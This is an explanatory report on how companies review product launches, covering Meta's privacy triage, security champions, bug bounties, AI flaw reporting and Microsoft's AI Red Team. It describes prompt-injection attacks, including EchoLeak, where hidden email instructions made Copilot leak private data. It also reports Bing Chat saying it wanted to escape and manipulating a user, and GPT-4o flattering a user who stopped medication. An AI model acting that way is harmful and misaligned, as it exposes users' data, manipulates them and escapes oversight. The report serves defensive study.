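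The following invented figures show how product teams' answers can affect triage. Of 1,400 launches a month, 70 are seriously risky. People review 140 launches and the AI decides the other 1,260. In the first column, product teams describe their projects well enough that 80% of the risky launches reach a person. In the second, teams give themselves the benefit of the doubt more often, and only 50% of the risky launches reach a person.

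| | 80% reach a person | 50% reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Risky launches that people review | 56 | 35 |
| Other launches that people review | 84 | 105 |
| Risky launches that only the AI reviews | 14 | 35 |
| Risky share of the AI's decisions | 1.1% | 2.8% |

Even the less candid teams do much better than random selection, which would send only seven risky launches to a person, so self-reported triage is still useful. But Meta could not easily tell the two columns apart, because in both its reviewers would be busy, would find serious problems, and would not see the risky launches that never reached them.

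Meta could also make triage depend less on the product team. It could send a project to a human reviewer whenever the code touches children's accounts or precise location, regardless of how the team answers the questionnaire. The FTC's examples of material risk work in roughly this way, since they include any product directed to minors, however safe its makers think it is. Protti's scanning of proposals and code could serve the same purpose if the team cannot overrule the results.

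### Checking a random sample

Randomly re-reviewing the low-risk decisions would show how many risky launches get past the questionnaire. This is a form of backcheck, in which someone else repeats a measurement to see whether the first tester reported truthfully. Suppose that in the example an expert re-examines 100 of the AI's 1,260 decisions each month and always recognises a risky launch. She would find about 13 risky launches a year with the more candid teams and about 33 with the less candid ones. One month's results would be weak evidence, because even with the less candid teams she would have about a 6% chance of finding none.

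An expert who sees only the questionnaire and the AI's decision can tell whether the AI drew the right conclusion from the answers. To learn whether the answers were right, she has to try the product, look at its code and talk to the engineers. By comparing her findings with the original forms, she could also learn which questions teams misread and which teams tend to understate their risks. Teams that know about the sampling might answer more carefully, since an expert could discover a mistaken "no".

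A sample is poor protection against rare disasters. If the expert checked 300 decisions and found no risky launches, their rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or about 150 a year in this example. Since Meta's human audits come later, a harmful feature may also reach users before an auditor checks it. Re-review mainly improves the triage of later launches. It should also include some decisions that people made, because nobody can tell whether the AI is worse without knowing people's error rate.

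An outsider already has a list to draw such a sample from, at least for privacy. The 2020 order requires Meta to send a list of all its privacy review decisions every quarter to an assessor, whom Meta selects subject to the FTC's approval. The assessor may not rely primarily on assertions by Meta's management and must identify the sampling and testing behind each finding. The first assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found in 2021 that "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme called for substantial further work, according to the regulatory news service MLex. The public could read only a redacted version, and Meta said the redactions protected confidential commercial information, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

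In 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order. The agency proposed to bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have let an outsider block launches. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) replied that the current assessment alone had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours. The dispute over the order continued in November 2026, when a lawyer for Meta argued that a federal court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

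Another outside auditor will check the protections for teenagers that Meta promised in a legal settlement, such as limits on night-time use, but not Meta's launch reviews in general. In August 2026 Meta settled a child safety case with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta and a committee of the attorneys general will jointly choose the auditor, who will have access to staff, systems and raw data. The auditor can report concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness, but need not otherwise follow the auditor's recommendations. The states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents may learn no more from this auditor than from the FTC's.

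### The chatbot guidelines

Approval by departments outside the product team does not always prevent harmful rules. "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document that Reuters exposed in August 2025, defined acceptable outputs for the staff and contractors who built and trained the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them.

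The guidelines were a policy document, and nobody has reported whether the chatbots also went through a launch review. Still, the people who approved the guidelines had varied expertise and included lawyers and policy staff, who would not normally belong to a product team. They were also human, so the case is evidence against simply preferring human reviewers to automated ones.

Meta later said it had included the passage in error, as US senator Ed Markey noted in a letter to the company. The passage was in a section on users who describe themselves as children, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. A careful reviewer would surely have turned to that section first, so several departments were less likely to overlook the passage, even in a 200-page document. Perhaps the reviewers read it and judged it tolerable, since the standards set out what was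 acceptable, not what was "ideal or even preferable". A lawyer may have asked whether the rule was lawful, and an engineer whether trainers could apply it, each assuming that someone else had asked whether it was decent.

Several signatures can therefore provide much less assurance than they seem to. Suppose each of three departments would miss a bad passage 30% of the time when reading carefully. If all three read the whole document and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they divide the pages between them, only one department reads the passage, and the chance of missing it is 30%. If all three consider such a passage acceptable, they will approve it every time. The document has three signatures in each case, so an executive can't tell from them which kind of review took place.

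Better detection might not have been enough. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite reporting that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, largely ignored employees who objected to giving minors access to chatbots capable of romantic role-play. If so, staff had found and reported the danger, and the failure was in acting on it. More reviewers below the chief executive would then have changed little. Meta had also received an outside warning in 2023, when Markey wrote to the company about the risks that chatbots posed to minors.

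An automated reviewer would not have solved this problem either. If Meta had used one to check chatbots against the approved standards, it would have consistently passed chatbots that flirted with children. A person can refuse to apply a rule that is plainly wrong, but several people who were in a position to object had approved this one. Reuters had no power over any launch, yet Meta withdrew the passages within weeks of Reuters asking about them, when the alternative was to defend them in public.

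## Software security inside product teams, with outside researchers as a check

Software companies ran short of security reviewers long before Meta ran short of privacy reviewers. For years, many of them had a small central group test each product shortly before release. Developers fixed the worst flaws the group found and left some of the others for the next version. Synopsys' *BSIMM Foundations Report* (2022), part of a yearly survey of corporate security programmes, says that this approach wasn't working and could not have scaled even if it had been. (BSIMM stands for Building Security In Maturity Model.)

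The 130 firms in the next edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), had about 3,600 central security staff for 270,000 developers and 97,000 applications. That is about 75 developers and 27 applications per specialist, even at firms that cared enough about security to have their programmes assessed.

Late testing also made flaws harder to fix. If a specialist finds just before launch that the email assistant obeys instructions hidden in a message, the team may have to redesign how the assistant reads mail, whereas fixing the flaw at the design stage might have taken an afternoon.

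Companies therefore moved much of the work into the product teams. At first, developers ran automatic scans while writing code. According to Synopsys, this prevented many flaws but still delayed people, now before each build instead of each release. More recently, companies have spread smaller, faster tests throughout development and operation.

### How companies divide the work

In January 2002, after several worms spread through Microsoft's software, its chairman Bill Gates told staff that security should come before new features. Two years later the company made a set of steps called the Security Development Lifecycle compulsory. Lipner and Howard, who worked on it at Microsoft, describe the steps in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). Developers take security training. While designing a product, they work out how an attacker could misuse each part of it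 (threat modelling). They scan the code with standard tools and feed the program malformed data to see whether it crashes. Before release, a central security team does a final review.

Under this arrangement, the product team does most of the testing, but others write the rules and help decide whether the team has followed them. Microsoft reported fewer serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, which went through an early version of the process, than for Windows 2000 over a similar period after release. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own before-and-after comparison and cannot show which steps made the difference.

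Many companies have also appointed security champions, developers with extra training and a direct link to the central group. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on combining development, security and operations, says that champions typically have the most security training in their team. Because they belong to the team, other programmers are less likely to see them as outsiders who hinder progress. The firms in BSIMM14 had about 7,500 champions, or one for every 36 developers.

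A champion on the email team would know details of the assistant that no central reviewer has time to learn. But the product manager who wants to launch on Thursday probably also writes the champion's performance review. The central group can give the champion advice and someone to call, but it usually can't protect her career.

Shared tools handle routine cases. The central group chooses a scanner that checks every change by every team for the kinds of flaw it can recognise. The group can then spend its time on risky changes, such as one that lets the email assistant open links or send replies. Somebody still has to decide which changes are risky, as at Meta. A champion can catch a dangerous change that a questionnaire would miss, if she is willing to delay her own team by reporting it.

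### Evidence on security champions

The largest samples come from the BSIMM surveys. In 2022, firms with security champions scored about 35% higher on average than firms without them, a difference of 13 points. In 2023, 80 of the 130 firms had champions, and those firms scored 25% higher than the rest, according to Synopsys' *BSIMM trends and recommendations*. Synopsys, which sold security services, wrote there that running a champions programme "has a measurable impact on total BSIMM scores".

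The full 2023 report is more careful, saying that champions and high scores appear to go together but that the data cannot show which causes which. Older security programmes score higher and are also more likely to have champions. Of the 49 firms assessed more than once, 78% had champions, compared with 52% of those assessed once. The report also gives two versions of its main comparison. In one, 88% of the highest-scoring firms and 38% of the lowest-scoring had champions. In the other, the figures are more than 80% and 20%.

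It is also unclear whether firms with high scores ship safer software. Assessors count how many of 126 security activities they observe at a firm, such as code review and training, but not the vulnerabilities in its products. Running a champions programme is itself one of the activities.

Academic studies look at champions more closely, in much smaller samples. *Security Champions Without Support* (Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues, 2023) followed five development teams at a large e-commerce company that had appointed champions. The researchers measured which security practices each team adopted and held 15 interviews. Adoption varied widely between teams. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment but agreed that the company's managers and security experts gave them too little support.

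Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*, surveyed 73 champions at the Norwegian software company Visma and held 11 interviews. Champions who had volunteered had different motives from those assigned by managers, and understood the job differently. The study helps explain why one company's programme might work while another's might exist only on paper. It did not measure whether champions reduce the number of vulnerabilities.

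There is better evidence for changing incentives directly. *Security Incentivization* (2026) compared development teams that received small payments for secure code with a control group. The median density of security issues was 0.05 in the paid teams and 0.08 in the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034). Both groups' code output grew at a similar rate, so the paid teams did not improve their figures by writing less. The paid teams' server-side code had almost no issues in later rounds of work, though the gain was smaller in user-facing code.

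Zvika Krieger complained that Meta gave product managers and engineers no incentive to prioritise privacy. The payment experiment suggests that a company can change what a product team builds without moving anyone to another department. Such payments work best for harms that somebody can already count, because developers paid to lower a count have no reason to look for harms outside it.

### Do people test their own code badly?

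Programming textbooks have long advised developers not to test their own programs, since they may write tests that confirm the code works. Experiments have found a strong tendency to write such tests, including among people testing code they did not write.

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tested software. The participants mostly tested what the specification said the program should do, and neglected what it might do in other circumstances. Greater expertise and fuller specifications only partly reduced this bias. A follow-up, *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994), varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. The bias appeared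 in every condition, and errors in the program sometimes made it worse. When testers explained their reasoning aloud, their comments showed that they were taking their ideas from the specification.

In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias* (Salman, Turhan and Vegas, 2018), 42 graduate students designed tests for a music app from its specification. Half had 30 minutes and half had an hour. The researchers' own list contained 18 tests that checked specified behaviour and 37 that went beyond it, and valid tests from the students later raised the second number to 50. Although lessons had encouraged the students to think of tests beyond the specification, they wrote significantly more tests that confirmed specified behaviour. Time pressure made no observable difference.

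None of these testers had written the software. If the email team hired an outside firm and gave it the assistant's specification, the firm would probably also start by checking that ordinary emails produce good summaries. Changing the tester's employer would do little to reduce this bias. The team would do better to tell the tester to make the assistant fail, or to withhold the specification until she has written some tests of her own.

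Programmers who test their own work have another handicap, because someone who has misunderstood the task may repeat the mistake in the tests. Michael Goldwasser, a computer scientist, ran each student's tests against every other student's program for the same assignment. Tests by students whose own programs were correct exposed 87% of the flawed programs, compared with 63% for tests by students whose programs were wrong. Part of the gap may reflect ability, since better programmers may also be better testers. But the students who reached 87% had just written the same program themselves, so building a program correctly is evidently good preparation for testing it.

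The experiments do not compare authors with outsiders on the same program, so they cannot show how large the authors' handicap is or whether their knowledge of the code outweighs it. An author knows which part of the code she wrote in a hurry, and she may well find more of the faults that depend on such details than an outsider would.

Adding testers who think alike brings little benefit. *Do Student Programmers All Tend to Write the Same Software Tests?* (Edwards and Shams, 2014) studied tests from a data structures course. The students' tests covered 95.4% of the branches in their code on average, but about 90% of the tests were alike, and together they detected only 13.6% of the bugs in the class's programs.

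*A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978) compared seven methods of testing a small program, using 59 experienced professionals. Individual ability varied enormously. Considering both errors found and cost, the best methods had two people test separately and then pool their findings. A product team could do this with two of its own members.

AI models now write many tests, and they can inherit the same weaknesses. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* gives preliminary evidence that ChatGPT also favours confirming tests. A model that reads faulty code may also treat the fault as intended behaviour. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models given buggy code wrote more tests that accepted the bug than models given the corrected code. A useful test should fail on the buggy version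 and pass on the corrected one, but only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code did so.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports a much better result. AI-written tests caught 20 of 29 past bugs in Python software, while existing human-written tests caught five. But the comparison favoured the AI, because the model wrote its tests for use when fixing the bug and had relevant context, while the human tests were general-purpose. The two results are compatible if the information a model receives matters as much as its capability. A product team that asks a model to write tests from the team's own code may get tests that miss the same problems the team does.

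### Paying outsiders for each flaw

Most large software companies also pay outsiders to look for security flaws. Black Duck's 2025 datasheet *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* reports that 104 of 121 surveyed firms hired outside penetration testers, who attack a system with the owner's permission. Only 31 ran a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a genuine flaw.

The company does not choose its bounty hunters and cannot stop them from examining a public product. It does decide which flaws qualify, how much to pay for each and often when the finder may publish. Bounty hunters earn nothing for reporting that the product is safe, so their incentives are the reverse of the product team's. They will tend to exaggerate a flaw's severity, and they may ignore slow, tedious problems that carry no reward.

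The classic study is *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), in which Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner examined the bounties for two web browsers over about three years:

| | Google Chrome | Mozilla Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |
| Total rewards | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
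| Average reward | about $1,160 | about $3,000 |

Each programme cost about as much as one additional security engineer and found far more flaws than one engineer was likely to find. But these costs include only the rewards, not the pay of the staff who sorted the reports. Employees might also have eventually found some of the same flaws. Around three-quarters of the flaws in the advisories were found outside the programmes, so the bounties supplemented the companies' own work but could not have replaced it.

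Rewards have risen a great deal since bounties first looked so economical. In its *Vulnerability Reward Program: 2024 in Review*, Google says it paid $3.4 million to 137 researchers for 337 valid reports about Chrome. That is about $10,000 per report, nearly nine times the earlier average before adjusting for inflation. The easy flaws may have gone, or Google may have to compete with other buyers.

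### Microsoft's security culture in 2024

In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials. Microsoft already had a compulsory security process, product teams with long experience of it, and large bounty programmes. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government body with members from agencies and private companies, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the break-in "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul.

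The hackers had used a signing key from 2016 to forge the credentials that let them in. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so after the procedure caused an outage in 2021. It had no automatic alert for old keys still in use. A security champion reviewing new code would have had little chance of catching this, because the danger came from neglected maintenance on an existing system.

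The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion first. Its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, and the department paid for a more expensive licence that included the necessary logs. Outside detection therefore depended on data that Microsoft controlled and sold, and customers without those logs could not have made the same check.

The board also improved the public account of what had happened. In September 2023, Microsoft published a theory of how the hackers had obtained the key. It later concluded that it had no evidence for an important part of the theory. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, which, unlike Microsoft, had no reason to leave it uncorrected.

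The board recommended that Microsoft consider putting security improvements ahead of new cloud features, much as Gates had told staff to do 22 years earlier. In May 2024 chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals. Judging by the payment experiment, the change in pay may matter more than the memo. Microsoft had no power to dismiss the board, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

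### Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI companies have copied parts of this model, such as having central specialists (Microsoft's AI red team, for example) and inviting outside evaluators before a launch. They have been slower to give uninvited people a way to report problems. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper on outside reporting, proposed three remedies. Researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaws and promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A shared coordination system would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

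In software security, a reportable vulnerability usually lets an attacker do something the owner forbids. Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw more broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not anyone intends harm. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 would qualify, although no attacker was involved. Many existing programmes would reject such a report or send it elsewhere. Google's AI bounty, for instance, covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and Google handles harmful content through separate channels.

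The same flaw can also affect several companies. If a researcher finds that white text in an email hijacks one assistant, the trick may work on rival assistants too. To report it, she currently has to find each company's form and enter much the same information again. The forms have between seven and 53 fields. Most have a field only for the model's name, or a space for free text, but developers also need the version and how the researcher accessed the model to reproduce the problem. There is little evidence that developers pass such reports to their competitors.

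FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, is designed to reduce this work. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing or sending evidence of such material may be a crime, the form directs those cases to the proper authorities. For other flaws, the reporter must fill in only six fields, though more are available. The system then produces a machine-readable report and, if the reporter wishes, sends it to the relevant developers, security agencies and incident databases.

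Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing terms. No one has yet measured the system's effect on how many people report flaws or how quickly companies fix them. Adoption is voluntary, and a company can still take no action on a properly formatted report.

Outside testers also need legal protection. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, a tester has to ask it, which may break the terms of service. The company could close her account or, in principle, sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend the researchers' accounts. Legal protection alone would not be enough, since a researcher can't test the model without an account.

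Governments have done more for conventional security testing. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges for good-faith security research. That policy concerns security flaws, and its application to someone testing for bias or bad medical advice is less clear. It also does not bind companies in civil cases. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against adding an exemption for AI safety research to the ban on bypassing digital locks.

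A broad promise would carry some risk for developers, because an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Security programmes limit this risk by setting conditions, such as not touching other people's data and giving the company time to fix a flaw before publication. Those conditions would suit the hidden-text test on the email assistant, which a researcher can run on her own inbox. They are harder to apply when the model's answer is itself dangerous, because a successful test could leave the researcher with instructions for a weapon.

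### AI audits and the limits of scale

Companies have always had more potential testers outside than inside, but few of those outsiders could spend weeks reading complicated code. AI models are changing that because they can do much of the reading. If a program's source code is public, a researcher can audit it this way without an invitation or special access.

Fixing the flaws in time can then become the hard part. Security researchers traditionally keep a flaw secret for weeks or months while the developer prepares a fix, on the assumption that few others will find it in the meantime. If a researcher can find the flaw with a model that anyone can rent, an attacker may be only days behind, and a slow fix becomes more dangerous. Cheap testing covers more of the software and is more likely to find flaws, but maintainers still have to check each report and repair the code.

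Reports that take little effort to produce can also be worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Someone who can produce reports with almost no effort can still benefit when 19 out of 20 are wrong, but a volunteer has to read all 20. Better models should reduce the share of false reports, particularly if programmes require a working demonstration, but the number of true reports will also rise.

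Product teams can use the same models as outside researchers, and can do so before release with the complete code and design documents. This may reduce the outsiders' advantage in finding flaws that are recognisable in any program, such as one that lets a stranger run commands on a server. A model can identify such a flaw without information about what the developers intended, but it needs that information to detect that a summary has dropped a word a patient needed. If it relies on the team's own code or instructions to define correct behaviour, it may treat the team's mistake as correct.

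Outsiders will find it harder to audit AI features than open-source software, because companies rarely publish the model or the code around it. A researcher can have an AI agent send an email assistant thousands of test messages in Tamil, which once would have required a funded project. But she sees only the answers, the company can limit her account, and the team may ship a new version before she finishes. As AI agents make testing cheaper, access and legal permission increasingly determine how much an outsider can test.

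## Microsoft's AI red team, one central team for many products

Microsoft has required its product teams to follow fixed security steps since 2004. Before release, it also sends its riskiest AI products to the AI Red Team, a central team that operates independently of the product teams, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the Microsoft AI red team's own account of its work. The team started in 2018 and at first looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older machine learning models. From 2021 to October 2024 it ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights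 from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

The work soon needed more than security experts. Ray explains in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* that the original group joined with Microsoft researchers who studied harm to society, and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. By 2024 its members spoke 17 languages between them.

### Finding without fixing

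The AI Red Team is "tasked only with identifying risks", and product teams have the resources to fix them. In between, according to Ray, a separate measurement team judges how serious each finding is.

This division has clear advantages because the testers have no launch date of their own and never judge their own fixes, which are made by the engineers who know the code. A small group of specialists can also spend all its time on attacks. But the central team is independent only in finding and reporting problems. People whose managers want the product released still decide whether to act on a finding, unless a release review requires them to address it first.

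In one of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues published, the arrangement worked well. An AI video-processing service relied on an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal systems with a malicious video file. The service's owners updated the component and cut it off from the network.

None of the other four case studies reports a fix, and some of those problems would be much harder to repair. In one, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender, then labelled 50 images per prompt by hand to look for stereotypes. A software update can't remove a bias like that, and a product manager could argue at length about how much of it is acceptable.

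### A chatbot and a user in distress

For each operation, the team describes the system, the person the testers imitate, the weakness that person runs into and the harm that could follow. In one case study, the testers held conversations of several turns with a chatbot while playing ordinary users in distress, such as someone who was grieving or talked about self-harm. The weakness was inadequate safety training, and the possible harm was to the user's mental health.

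Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone deliberately makes the model produce it. They also complain that most safety research assumes an attacker.

Security expertise was not enough to judge such answers, so the team worked with Microsoft's researchers and with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testers. The guidelines set out scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible harms by severity. They were still unfinished in January 2025, three months before GPT-4o, after an OpenAI update, produced a message congratulating a user who had stopped taking medication. The case study does not say how the chatbots replied or whether anyone changed them, so it is evidence only about the team's method.

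Testers also have to learn about the product. The team starts each operation by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read encoded text does not need testing against encoded instructions. A given model is also far more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps with fiction.

A central team can't know every field this well, so some product teams bring in experts themselves. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the developers of Copilot Health, an assistant for medical questions, worried that users would leave out relevant details. Someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could change the advice. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate the product. For the most severe risks, such as biological and chemical weapons,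 Microsoft worked with eight outside specialist firms and government institutes in the year the report covers.

### Why the team automated its attacks

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Microsoft began building many more AI products. These products also took new kinds of input, such as images and speech, and some could act on a user's behalf. The red team had more operations to run and more to test in each one, which Bullwinkel and colleagues say made fully manual testing impractical.

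Language models take more work to test because the same message can get a different answer each time. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a certain message 2% of the time. A tester who sends it once will almost certainly see nothing wrong. If she sends it 50 times, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply, and with 200 attempts the chance is 98%. Testing 20 scenarios in eight languages, with ten wordings of each and 50 repeats, would take 80,000 conversations, or about 33 working weeks for one person at a minute per conversation.

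In February 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT, an open-source tool that automates parts of red teaming. A tester still has to decide which objectives are worth pursuing, such as getting an email assistant to reveal a private message. PyRIT can then supply test prompts, rewrite them in many forms, hold a conversation that adapts to the system's replies, and score the results.

She also has to check the scores. PyRIT can use an AI model as the judge, which works well for hate speech but is less reliable in fields such as medicine. Microsoft says its researchers have since found serious problems with the validity of AI judges and of common red teaming metrics. If the judge cannot recognise bad medical advice, scoring 80,000 conversations will give a precise but wrong result.

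### New harms and known harms

PyRIT mostly automates variations on known attacks. Standard safety benchmarks have a similar limit, since each is a fixed set of tests for harms that people have already defined. They are good for comparing models and checking whether a fix worked. Finding a new kind of harm takes people who explore the product without a fixed list. The AI Red Team does this work itself, while partner teams run the benchmarks.

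Exploration can then reveal new behaviors for the measurers to measure. Phi-4, one of Microsoft's small models, has a version that accepts speech. Red teaming showed that this version would guess speakers' personal characteristics, such as where they came from, based on their voices. It did so in 27% of test prompts. Adding an instruction not to make such guesses reduced the rate to 0.4%.

Rerunning a test like this takes little imagination, and a product team can do it for every new version. After launching an image generator in autumn 2025, Microsoft's AI division built an automated set of safety tests for the product and used it on the next model the following spring.

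Exploration is harder to hand over to product teams. Microsoft's product teams red team their own systems, with guidance and tools from the specialists, and they may well find faults that only someone familiar with the product would look for. But they have spent months imagining people using the product as intended, so they may overlook ways to misuse it. Even measurement is safer to delegate if someone outside the product team chooses the tests and the pass mark. For example, the AI Red Team and a central review group identified the main risks of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send a user's emails and arrange meetings, but the product team designed and ran the evaluations. Microsoft reports that these "showed a higher degree of resistance" to attack, but doesn't say what it was higher than.

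### Which launches get a central review

Microsoft has several levels of review, and the red team sees only a small share of launches. An employee planning a generative AI release answers a short set of factual questions, and software then assigns requirements. Those requirements depend on the product team's own answers, as at Meta, though Microsoft says it has added quality checks. Experts from across the company then advise on the release.

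A second, stricter review covers what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Copilot Cowork went through this review because it can act for its user.

The AI Red Team tests the products that Microsoft considers most novel or dangerous. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, the company said it was setting up processes to send the team every high-risk generative AI product (Microsoft, 2023). The team's founder later wrote in SC Media that the team had tested every flagship Copilot, every release of Phi and every flagship model on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

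| | Earlier count | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI cases reviewed | More than 1,300 (2024) | Nearly 2,500 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
| AI Red Team operations | 67 (2024) | More than 100 (2025) |

The red team therefore ran about one operation for every 20 cases in 2024, and one for every 25 in the latest figures. These ratios are rough, because the latest counts of cases and operations cover periods that only partly overlap, some cases are minor upgrades, and one operation can cover several products. Still, the number of cases nearly doubled while operations grew by half.

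Testing a low share of launches need not be a mistake. In the earlier worked example, the central team matched the product team once the launches it tested accounted for about 32% of all serious harms. A team that tests one launch in 20 would reach that figure only if its launches were more than six times as dangerous as the average. Microsoft's flagship assistants could plausibly be that dangerous because they reach enormous numbers of people, but it is less plausible that the company can always recognise the dangerous launches among its less famous products.

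It is also hard to tell who can stop a release. Microsoft bans some uses, and the experts who conduct Sensitive Use reviews can impose extra requirements. Difficult questions can go to a council led by Microsoft's president and chief technology officer. But in its accounts of release reviews, Microsoft does not say who decides when a product team and its reviewers disagree. It reports more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews in the latest year but not how many ended in a refusal or delay, so an outsider cannot tell whether reviewers often change launches or mostly approve them with advice.

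### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of users. According to Microsoft, dozens of security and responsible AI experts had already spent hundreds of hours looking for risks, including those that could arise in normal use. Other experts had separately tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot.

The chatbot soon told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It also claimed that he was not happily married (Fortune, 2023). Such behaviour tended to appear in long conversations, and within the month Microsoft had limited each chat to five turns.

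The testers had examined the whole product, so coverage was not the problem with this launch. Microsoft has not said whether they saw the chatbot behave this way. The speed of the remedy suggests that they either missed the behaviour or did not realise how bad it could get, because Microsoft could easily have set the same limit before launch if it had known of the danger. The Decoder found it odd that Microsoft later chose Bing Chat as its example of thorough red teaming, and noted reports that OpenAI had warned against the launch. The hundreds of hours of testing are a measure of effort and do not establish whether the testers held a long, personal conversation like Roose's.

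People outside Microsoft had found and reported the problem before the February launch. Microsoft had tested the chatbot publicly in India in November 2022, and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that users there complained about it. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on earlier models, and had learned from it. Microsoft failed to act on the complaints, either because nobody connected them with the coming launch or because somebody did and thought them tolerable.

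Microsoft may have run the Indian test without a review. Since 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI had run a joint safety board to examine powerful models before release. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there and confirmed it after the article appeared. In its 2023 statement for the summit, Microsoft had named GPT-4 as a model that went through the board's process. Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India.

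### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails, chats and documents. If someone received an email with hidden instructions and later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the assistant might follow those instructions and pass private information to the attacker. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, before it became public in June, and said no customers had been affected.

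The red team knew about this kind of attack. In the same month that Aim Security reported EchoLeak, Bullwinkel and colleagues published their paper, which uses a similar attack on an email assistant to explain the team's terminology. The team had also extracted private data with such attacks in several operations. Microsoft had built filters against them, and Copilot's product teams had gone through security, privacy and AI reviews before each release. An outside body had certified the product's risk management in early 2025, but such certification covers how a company manages risk, not whether anyone has looked for a particular flaw.

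The product was covered and the general danger was known, but nobody at Microsoft seems to have found, or at least blocked, this particular way past the defences. An outside group can pick one product and keep testing it for as long as it likes, whereas the AI Red Team averaged more than one operation a week in 2024.

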